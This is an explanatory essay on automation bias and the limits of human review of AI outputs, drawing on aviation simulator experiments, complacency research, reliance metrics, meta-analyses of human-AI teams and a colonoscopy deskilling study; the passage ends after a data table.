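# Automation bias, digital literacy and the limits of human oversight of AI

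## What automation bias is and what human reviewers are asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to ignore or discount evidence against it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it in medicine, in military operations and in ordinary work with AI. It matters most where an institution relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes, as when a radiologist signs off a scan that software has already read, or an official approves a benefit decision that a computer has worked out. A reviewer inclined to agree with the system is a weaker check than the institution expects.

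In an early demonstration of automation bias, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one as crews handled a simulated emergency that involved an engine shutdown. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the emergency was an engine fire, and the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots with that checklist followed it, while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports the same split but says only that crews shut down "an engine". Neither account gives the number of crews, so the figures are better read as evidence of a large gap than as precise rates.

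A quarter of the pilots using the paper checklist also made the error, so automation accounts for the difference between the groups, not the whole 75%. Mosier and colleagues argued that anything that makes a checklist more automatic, including the old habit of running through the steps from memory, discourages crews from gathering information.

### The terms

*Automation Bias*, a later study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the bias by its mechanism, in which people use the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Reading one display is quicker than comparing six gauges and usually gives the same answer, but the shortcut produces two kinds of error.

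| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on a system's wrong output | A pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the checklist calls for it |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | A pilot leaves an altitude drift uncorrected because no alert sounds |
| Complacency | Checking a system less than its real error rate warrants | After a quiet month, a plant operator stops comparing the alarm panel with the gauges |
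| Over-reliance | Accepting advice that is wrong | A doctor drops a correct diagnosis in favour of the software's wrong one |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | A pharmacist dismisses a correct drug warning after a run of false ones |

These terms overlap. In a commission error, over-reliance leads a person to act on the system's advice. In an omission error, there is no advice to accept, and the person takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Complacency describes how someone checks the system, regardless of the outcome, and one influential account traces it to where people direct their attention. A complacent operator can go for years without an error if the system never fails on their shift.

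Under-reliance belongs on the list because a reviewer who rejected everything would show no automation bias but would be useless. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake later override it even when it outperforms them.

Their definition also requires contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when the instruments visibly disagree shows automation bias; without any such conflict, the pilot simply had bad information. The definition excludes errors caused by an impossible workload too.

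### An experiment with and without the aid

The 1992 study did not establish whether automation makes people less watchful in general or whether they would miss the same things without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this by giving two groups the same simulated flight task and only one group a computer aid. Skitka's final report to the US space agency NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

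Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

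The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a prompt that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. One student resisted all six wrong prompts, while 23% followed every one.

The omission result is stronger than the commission result. Both groups faced the same six events on the same gauges, so the presence of the aid explains the gap between them. The commission figure has no comparison group, because participants without the aid received no prompts to follow. It measures only how often students followed wrong prompts in this task.

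The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in flagging events and in the prompts it gave, but they estimated about 81% and 82% respectively. They followed its wrong prompts even though they expected more of them than there were. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today describes a trial in which trained pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When a false fire message later appeared on the alerting display, almost all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a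 fire.

The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. The aid's correct prompts prevented more errors than its failures caused. But the errors it caused all occurred on events where the aid failed, which are the cases an institution keeps a human reviewer to catch.

### Forms of oversight

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system or reviews its outputs and can correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight has to be set up deliberately, with someone assigning the role, training the person who fills it and giving that person a place in the organisation. Some laws now require oversight, including the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Overseers' daily tasks vary a good deal.

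Often a person approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads the software's report on a head scan and corrects it where necessary. The reviewer usually sees the output before deciding anything, which makes commission errors more likely, but they can also miss a finding that the software left out.

In other settings, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed, as with an autonomous vehicle. The person has nothing to do for long stretches, and the typical failure is an omission error.

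In a third arrangement, people review a sample of cases or the overall results after the decisions have been made. A hospital's safety officer might track an AI tool's error rate over several weeks. This comes too late for the patients already treated, but some faults are hard to see any other way. For example, reviewers usually have to compare many decisions to tell whether a hiring system treats one group worse than another.

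Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations should often combine these, with front-line staff able to report suspicious patterns to the developers.

They also describe three aims an institution might set for oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is a safe handover when the system fails, the second is detecting and overriding wrong outputs, and the third is what they call synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. In the flight experiment, students who used the aid scored 88.7, clearly above the 83.7 of those without it but barely above the aid, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. Skitka remarks that the students using the aid performed almost exactly at the automation's level of reliability.

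### What the reviewer has to do

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, trust that judgment over the system's, and be able to act on it. Suppose the software has missed a small bleed on a head scan. The radiologist has to look closely at a region that isn't highlighted on the screen, decide that a faint patch is blood and not a scanner artefact, and hold to that view while the software displays a low probability of bleeding. The radiologist also needs the authority, time and means to change the report.

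Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. This requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available and at a cost the organisation will accept.

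Their scheme does not list trust in one's own judgment separately, though willingness to act comes closest. Such trust should be listed separately because a reviewer can see the problem, understand it correctly and still defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, where a person never checks the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, where the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. A clearer display might help someone who has not looked at the evidence, but it offers much less to someone who has seen it and still believes the system.

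A reviewer must succeed at all four tasks to stop an error, so modest weaknesses in each add up. A reviewer who succeeded at each task nine times in ten, independently of the others, would stop only about two errors in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Real reviewers' failures are surely not independent, but this illustration shows why a competent reviewer may still miss errors.

Not all four are within the reviewer's control, either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to users, technical design and organisations. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates only an illusion of control.

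### Corrupted output

The researchers planted the errors in the flight experiments. In working systems, systematic errors, which recur in the same direction or under the same conditions, are the most difficult for reviewers. The term "corrupted output" covers these errors whether they come from malfunction, bad or outdated data, learned bias or deliberate tampering.

Malfunction is the clearest case. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

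Problems with data can be harder to notice. A model learns from past cases, so it becomes less accurate as patients, equipment or habits change, which engineers call drift. Learned bias comes from the training data. For example, a hiring model trained on an employer's past choices can reproduce the employer's prejudices. Tampering includes adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the system misreads it.

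The reviewer's first task is to notice the problem, which is much harder for some of these kinds of corruption than for others, even when the error rate is the same. A broken display may look broken, but a drifting model's outputs look the same as when it was accurate. Each decision of a biased model can seem reasonable when a reviewer sees it alone. An attacker has good reason to choose an error that looks normal.

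### Three kinds of knowledge

Proposals to strengthen human review often call for better-educated reviewers, but they tend to conflate three kinds of competence. Digital literacy, the broadest, is the ability to use digital tools and judge their output critically. AI literacy is the part of digital literacy that covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, such as reading a scan, and a person can have a lot of it without knowing anything about software.

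Domain experts and developers can catch different problems. An experienced radiologist may spot a bleed that the model missed but not know that the model was trained on images from another hospital's scanners. An engineer may see from the logs that the model is drifting but be unable to tell blood from shadow on a scan. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign domain experts to evaluate outputs and developers to monitor technical performance.

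Expertise in the task does not by itself protect against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. How well AI literacy protects against it is a separate empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how AI literacy is defined. Some definitions mostly cover using AI tools effectively, which is a different skill from finding their mistakes.

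### Present AI tools

Most of the founding experiments used simple automation with a fixed set of messages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on newer tools in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They regard both kinds of error as demonstrated for older, non-AI systems in aviation and monitoring tasks. For AI, they find evidence of automation bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and note that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

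Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. An experimenter can assign the level of effort but not people's attitudes, so the link with attitudes is a correlation. The effort result fits well with the older idea of automation bias as a mental shortcut.

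The same review also reports effects that go beyond accepting a single wrong answer. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. In another, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If that result holds more widely, checking a system's output could weaken the independent skill that checking requires. Bengio and colleagues caution that research on such effects is at an early stage, with few long-term studies.

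Researchers have proposed countering automation bias with greater accountability, AI literacy teaching and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on an AI system. How useful these measures are depends heavily on the task, the people and the setting. They can also conflict with people's incentives, because people hand work to AI for convenience and lose some of that convenience if they have to redo the work.

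## When deferring to a machine is a mistake, and how that is measured

A reviewer can make a system's results worse, because reviewers overturn some right outputs as well as fix some wrong ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the system is right.

### The accuracy of a reviewed system

Let r be the share of outputs that the system gets right. Let a be the chance that the reviewer keeps a right output, and c the chance that the reviewer ends with the right answer when the output is wrong. The accuracy of the reviewed system is then

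r·a + (1−r)·c

where r·a counts the right outputs that survive review and (1−r)·c the wrong ones that the reviewer repairs.

A hypothetical reviewer has a = 0.95 and c = 0.4, and scores 0.80 when working without the system. This value of c is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of input, participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

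| System's accuracy (r) | With the reviewer | Better than the system alone? | Better than the person alone (0.80)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.675 | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | 0.785 | Yes | No |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.923 | No | Yes |

At r = 0.9, the reviewer corrects 4 cases in every 100 and introduces errors in 4.5, so the result is slightly worse than the system alone. At r = 0.5, the reviewer corrects 20 and introduces errors in 2.5. That is a large improvement on the system alone, but the institution would get better results still by letting the person work without it.

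Subtracting r from the formula gives the break-even condition. The reviewer improves on the system only if

(1−r)·c > r·(1−a)

that is, only if repairs outnumber spoiled cases. Solving for r gives r < c/(c + 1 − a), which for this reviewer is about 0.89. The same algebra shows that the reviewed system beats the unaided person only when r is above about 0.73. Between those two values the combination beats both, and a trial of AI-assisted heart-sound diagnosis used the same two comparisons as its criteria for successful oversight.

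The flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues is close to break-even. The students' error rates imply about 5.6 correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, so their average score of 88.7 must include about 83 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right. That gives c ≈ 0.47 and a ≈ 0.94, or 5.6 repairs and 4.9 spoiled cases. This reconstruction is rough because it assumes that every student who resisted a wrong prompt then responded correctly.

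A low c does not prove automation bias. The reviewer in the table scores 0.80 alone but only 0.4 on the cases the system gets wrong. The wrong output may mislead the reviewer, or the system may fail on cases that people also find hard. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs a second group to judge the same cases without the system.

### What experiments on human–AI combinations found

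*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared these using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, people and AI together scored well above people alone (g = 0.64) but below whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

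The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of this evidence concerns something like a reviewer's job.

Two experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone would have been more accurate. In the other, they classified pictures of birds, scoring 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

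The accuracy formula implies that the hotel-review participants, who ended at 69% accuracy, must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its wrong ones. The bird participants, who ended at 90%, must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers, even if they overturned none of its right ones. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not vary people's skill within a single task.

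In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier review, using AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in that review. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results came with a score for the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown a person making the AI's answers worse. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

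Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular hospital or benefits office will fare. When researchers compare a human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone, they can identify the better one after seeing the scores. An institution has to choose beforehand, and corrupted output can change which one is better without warning.

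### The strongest case for deferring

In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates several language models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases and in 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases, so the physicians scored below about 42%.

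The test is harder than an ordinary medical exam question. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which the doctor or the system has to choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

Suppose a physician reviewed such a system, with r = 0.83. If the physician overturned one right diagnosis in ten, they would have to correct about 49% of the wrong ones to break even. That is a higher success rate than the physicians achieved on the complex cases as a whole, and the cases the system missed were probably not the easy ones. A physician who overturned only one right diagnosis in twenty would have to correct about 24%, which looks more attainable. On these figures, a physician who overrules the system freely will probably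 reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a clinic. The system's scores give r and unaided physicians' scores give the baseline, but a and c depend on what physicians do after seeing the system's answer. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is still to come. A score on one set of cases also does not rule out later drift.

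### When checking is worth the effort

Deferring to a system that is usually right may be sensible. Checking takes time and attention, and a person who skips a check that was very unlikely to find an error has arguably made no mistake, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

Research on mental effort gives this some support. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes evidence that people weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes. They are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would be embarrassing, such as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may rely on a model's output when a task demands more than they have.

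A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Let k be the cost of a check, r̂ the reliability the reviewer believes the system to have, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Checking pays only if

k < (1−r̂)·d·L

The right-hand side is the loss a reviewer expects to prevent by checking.

Suppose a check costs k = 1 and catches an error with probability d = 0.5, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L = 40. A reviewer who believes the system is 96% reliable expects a check to save 0.04 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.8, which is less than it costs. Checking seems worthwhile only to a reviewer who believes reliability is below 95%. If a data fault cuts the system's true reliability to 50%, a check would save an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10, ten times its cost, but the reviewer still believes the system is 96% reliable and so doesn't check.

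Corruption lowers r but doesn't change r̂, the reviewer's estimate of r. The estimate can stay unchanged for a long time because a reviewer who has stopped checking no longer collects the evidence that would change it. In the model, complacency means skipping checks that would be worthwhile at the true r, whatever the value of r̂.

The objection is right that a single accepted error proves little about the person who accepted it. The test is whether their checking habits suit the system as it is now. An institution may also have more at stake than its reviewer. If the reviewer bears only a quarter of the loss, L falls to 10, and checking stops being worthwhile for them once they believe the system is more than 80% reliable, even though the institution would want checks up to 95%.

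The model probably doesn't explain every case of over-reliance. It fits the labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, where people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. It fits the flight experiment less well because the students underestimated the aid, so an inflated r̂ cannot explain their errors. The joystick task may have made checking difficult, the students may have cared little about the outcome, or they may not have been weighing the effort of checking against its benefits at all.

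Digital literacy could help by correcting r̂ or by raising d. In the example, a reviewer who learned to find errors more than 62.5% of the time would have reason to check even while believing the system to be 96% reliable. Correcting r̂ is hard because a general lesson that AI makes mistakes lowers it for every system, including those whose reliability the reviewer already judges correctly. The reviewer needs to know that this particular system has got worse since last month.

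### How much evidence to demand before overriding

A reviewer who does check still has to decide how strong the signs of an error must be before overriding the system. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treat this as signal detection, which measures separately how well people can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they call an output wrong. They are developing a commercial test of AI skills, but the statistics they use are standard.

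The reviewer in the worked example catches 40% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of correct ones. If each case has only two possible answers, so that catching an error also fixes it, these rates correspond to a gap of about 1.39 standard deviations between how suspicious wrong and correct outputs look to the reviewer. The table keeps the reviewer's ability to tell them apart fixed and varies only how readily the reviewer overrides the machine.

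| Readiness to override | a | c | Accuracy at r = 0.9 | Accuracy at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| As in the worked example | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.675 |
| High | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When the system is 90% accurate, the most deferential of these three reviewers does best and is the only one to outperform the system alone, despite catching fewer than one in five of its errors. The same reviewer does worst when the system's accuracy drops to 50%.

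According to Peh and colleagues, if missing an error and overriding a right output are equally bad, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is more than r/(1−r) times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a right one, where r is the probability that the output is right. That threshold is 9 at r = 0.9 and 1 at r = 0.5. It is lower if missed errors are worse and higher if false alarms are worse. Counting only the errors a reviewer catches would reward suspecting every output, so a fair test must also include right outputs, some of them surprising, and count how many the reviewer leaves alone.

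### Measuring reliance

The crudest measure in experiments is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. High agreement does not necessarily mean deference. In a hypothetical experiment, a reviewer judges 100 cases alone, each with two possible answers, then sees the system's output and can change each answer.

| Before seeing the output | Cases | After seeing it |
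|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and system both right | 74 | Keeps the right answer in all 74 |
| Reviewer wrong, system right | 16 | Switches to the right answer in 12 |
| Reviewer right, system wrong | 6 | Keeps the right answer in 3 |
| Reviewer and system both wrong | 4 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 4 |

The final answers match the system's in 93 cases, but someone who never looked at the output would have reached the same answer in 78. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a person relied on the system or happened to reach the same answer, or whether any reliance was appropriate.

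Many researchers therefore count how often people switch from their own answer to the system's. Here the reviewer switched in 15 of the 22 cases of disagreement. Twelve of those switches improved the answer and 3 introduced an error, so researchers studying over-reliance have to count switches to wrong advice separately. The reviewer made 3 of a possible 6 such switches.

For numerical estimates, experimenters measure deference by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates a repair bill at 100, sees the system's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, but whether that was a mistake depends on the actual bill.

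Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that builds in correctness. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person ends up right. In the example it is 12/16, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays right. In the example it is 3/6, or 0.5.

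A reviewer who always followed the system's advice would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. A single average could hide either failing. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with those based on features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was right.

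The pair leaves out cases where the person and the system start with the same answer, so it does not give a and c directly. In the example, a is 86/90, about 0.96, and c is 3/10. With review, the system gets 89 cases right, one fewer than it gets alone, even though the reviewer made good use of correct advice. Relative self-reliance also rests on only six cases. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, which leaves fewer cases for measuring relative self-reliance unless the experimenter adds errors deliberately.

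Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found little agreement on method. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, and ten used a measure called relative AI reliance. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, who may lack both a professional's skill and a professional's reasons to care about a mistake.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people also gave their own answer before seeing the system's, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether they switched. Recording a judgment beforehand is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Many working reviewers see the system's output before they have formed a view, so these experiments may understate how much such reviewers defer.

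All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation often has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice, that a reply can be partly right, and that many questions have no agreed correct answer. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text users keep in their final version, whether they open the sources, and, in controlled studies with planted errors, how closely their reliance on the model matches its correctness.

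## Why people stop watching a system that usually works

A reviewer who believes a system is reliable may reasonably conclude that checking it takes more effort than it saves. Few reviewers make this calculation consciously. Their attention drifts gradually, and they find little reason in everyday experience to bring it back.

Suppose a pharmacist checks the doses that a computer proposes for 200 prescriptions a day. The computer gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, and a careful check catches half of the wrong ones. The pharmacist will therefore find about one error in every 2,000 checks, or one every ten working days. Answering the phone or serving a waiting customer gets an immediate result, so the pharmacist starts to give each dose a few seconds instead of thirty. This rarely causes harm, because 999 doses in 1,000 are right. The pharmacist may never hear about a wrong dose that gets through,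 so a quick glance comes to seem like enough. When a faulty software update later makes wrong doses common, the pharmacist no longer looks closely enough to notice.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this kind of drift makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed at a constant low or high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

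After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. The constant condition included a routine that performed poorly throughout, so a high success rate probably doesn't fully explain the difference, and steadiness seems to matter too. People can decide early how much attention a steady system needs and then stop revising that estimate, whereas a system that keeps changing gives them repeated reasons to look again.

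When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. They could therefore see the failures, but the other two tasks drew their attention away. Divided attention probably also contributed to the omission errors in the later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, where the students had a joystick task to do as well.

These sessions lasted half an hour, so they don't show that someone with nothing else to do will watch well for longer. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that vigilance, the ability to stay alert to rare signals, declines over a long watch even when the watcher has no other task. A safety driver in an autonomous car has few distractions at first, but may look for one after some hours.

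### Looking without registering

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a model in which attention accounts for much of both complacency and automation bias. A system's reliability and consistency, together with a person's attitude to technology, incline them to check it less. How far they do so depends on their workload and other tasks. Someone who checks less gradually loses track of what is happening, but this causes an error only if the system fails in the meantime.

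The model has two feedback loops. Each uneventful shift strengthens the tendency to check less, and each failure the person notices weakens it. A reliable system produces far more uneventful shifts than failures, so the first loop usually dominates. Some trainers try to strengthen the second by exposing people to failures on purpose. The model also helps to explain why Parasuraman and Manzey find complacency in experts as well as novices, and why simple practice does not cure it, since practice with a system that works mostly gets people used to not needing to check.

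Attention can fail in two ways. A person may check the raw information less often, as when a plant operator stops comparing the alarm panel with the gauges. Or the person may look at the right gauge but, expecting a normal value, fail to notice an abnormal one. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss participants who called up every reading they needed to expose a wrong automated diagnosis but still followed the diagnosis. Some of them may have understood the readings and decided to trust the system anyway, which is a separate problem.

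This makes it harder to verify that a review took place. A hospital can't tell from its logs whether a radiologist was searching for a bleed or confirming the software's negative result, even if the logs show that the radiologist opened every image in the scan and spent a normal amount of time on each.

### The prevalence effect

People searching for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a mammogram, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are paying attention. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. One cause is that people give up sooner because they find nothing in nearly every search. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

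The second cause would affect even an ideal reviewer. As noted earlier, the strength of evidence needed to justify an override is r/(1−r), which rises with the system's accuracy, r. To the hypothetical reviewer, wrong outputs look, on average, 1.39 standard deviations more suspicious than right ones. If this reviewer sets the threshold for overriding to be right as often as possible, the share of errors caught falls steeply as the system becomes more accurate.

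| System's accuracy (r) | Evidence needed before overriding | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.5% |

The reviewer's eyesight and skill are the same in every row. At 99% accuracy, almost anything that looks like an error is a false alarm, so a reviewer who wants the best overall score lets nearly everything through. To catch three in four errors again, the reviewer would have to treat a missed error as about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may well be right for a missed tumour, but an employer who counts delays and false alarms and rarely hears about misses pushes staff to flag less.

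Real reviewers do not calculate thresholds, and the table assumes that each case has only two possible answers. The table still shows that reviewers can miss most errors without being lazy or having lost skill. It also shows that a reviewer whose threshold suits a 99% accurate system will still catch almost no errors after a fault cuts the system's accuracy to 50%, while a reviewer who knew of the fault could catch three-quarters of them.

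### Better AI and less effort

In a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested whether people put in less effort when they believe the AI is better. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. They checked the AI's claims, spent longer on each application and delegated less than recruiters with better AI.

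That reversal requires the extra effort to correct many mistakes. Suppose a recruiter with the 85% AI accepts every recommendation and gets 85% right. To match that, a recruiter with the 75% AI who wrongly overturns one right recommendation in twenty must correct 55% of the wrong ones. In the experiment on multimodal AI, participants overrode only about 40% of wrong advice. The higher rate needed here suggests that an attentive professional reviewing résumés can often see what the AI missed.

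Unlike the participants in the flight simulations, the recruiters had no second task competing for their attention. Believing that the AI was good was enough to make them work less. Because Dell'Acqua told them how good the AI was, the experiment shows how an expectation affects effort, but not how quickly people form one from experience.

By the same arithmetic, inattention seems to do the most harm when an AI is good enough that people defer to it but still makes mistakes they could fix. Someone who accepts everything from a 99% accurate AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, compared with fifteen for an 85% accurate AI. Dell'Acqua argues that employers should design the way people work with AI so that people stay engaged, not that employers should buy worse AI.

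### The ironies of automation

In the cases so far, the reviewer could have caught the error by paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a longer-term worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long periods. To take over, an operator needs manual skill and an understanding of the plant's current state. Operators used to gain both by running the plant themselves, which they now seldom do.

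The operator of an automated plant may need more training than a manual operator, because the job consists of rare and difficult interventions with little daily practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills they learned before automation, which their successors will not have. An institution could therefore run a new system safely for a decade and discover the lack of skills only when its older staff retire.

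Lost attention and lost skill affect different parts of the reviewer's task. An inattentive radiologist fails to notice a faint patch on a scan, but could identify it if a colleague pointed it out. A radiologist who has lost the skill sees the patch but cannot tell whether it is blood. A break or a change of task might help the inattentive radiologist, while the one who has lost the skill needs practice at reading scans unaided.

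### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study is also the source of the 6% fall in tumour detection that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place.

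| Procedures | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

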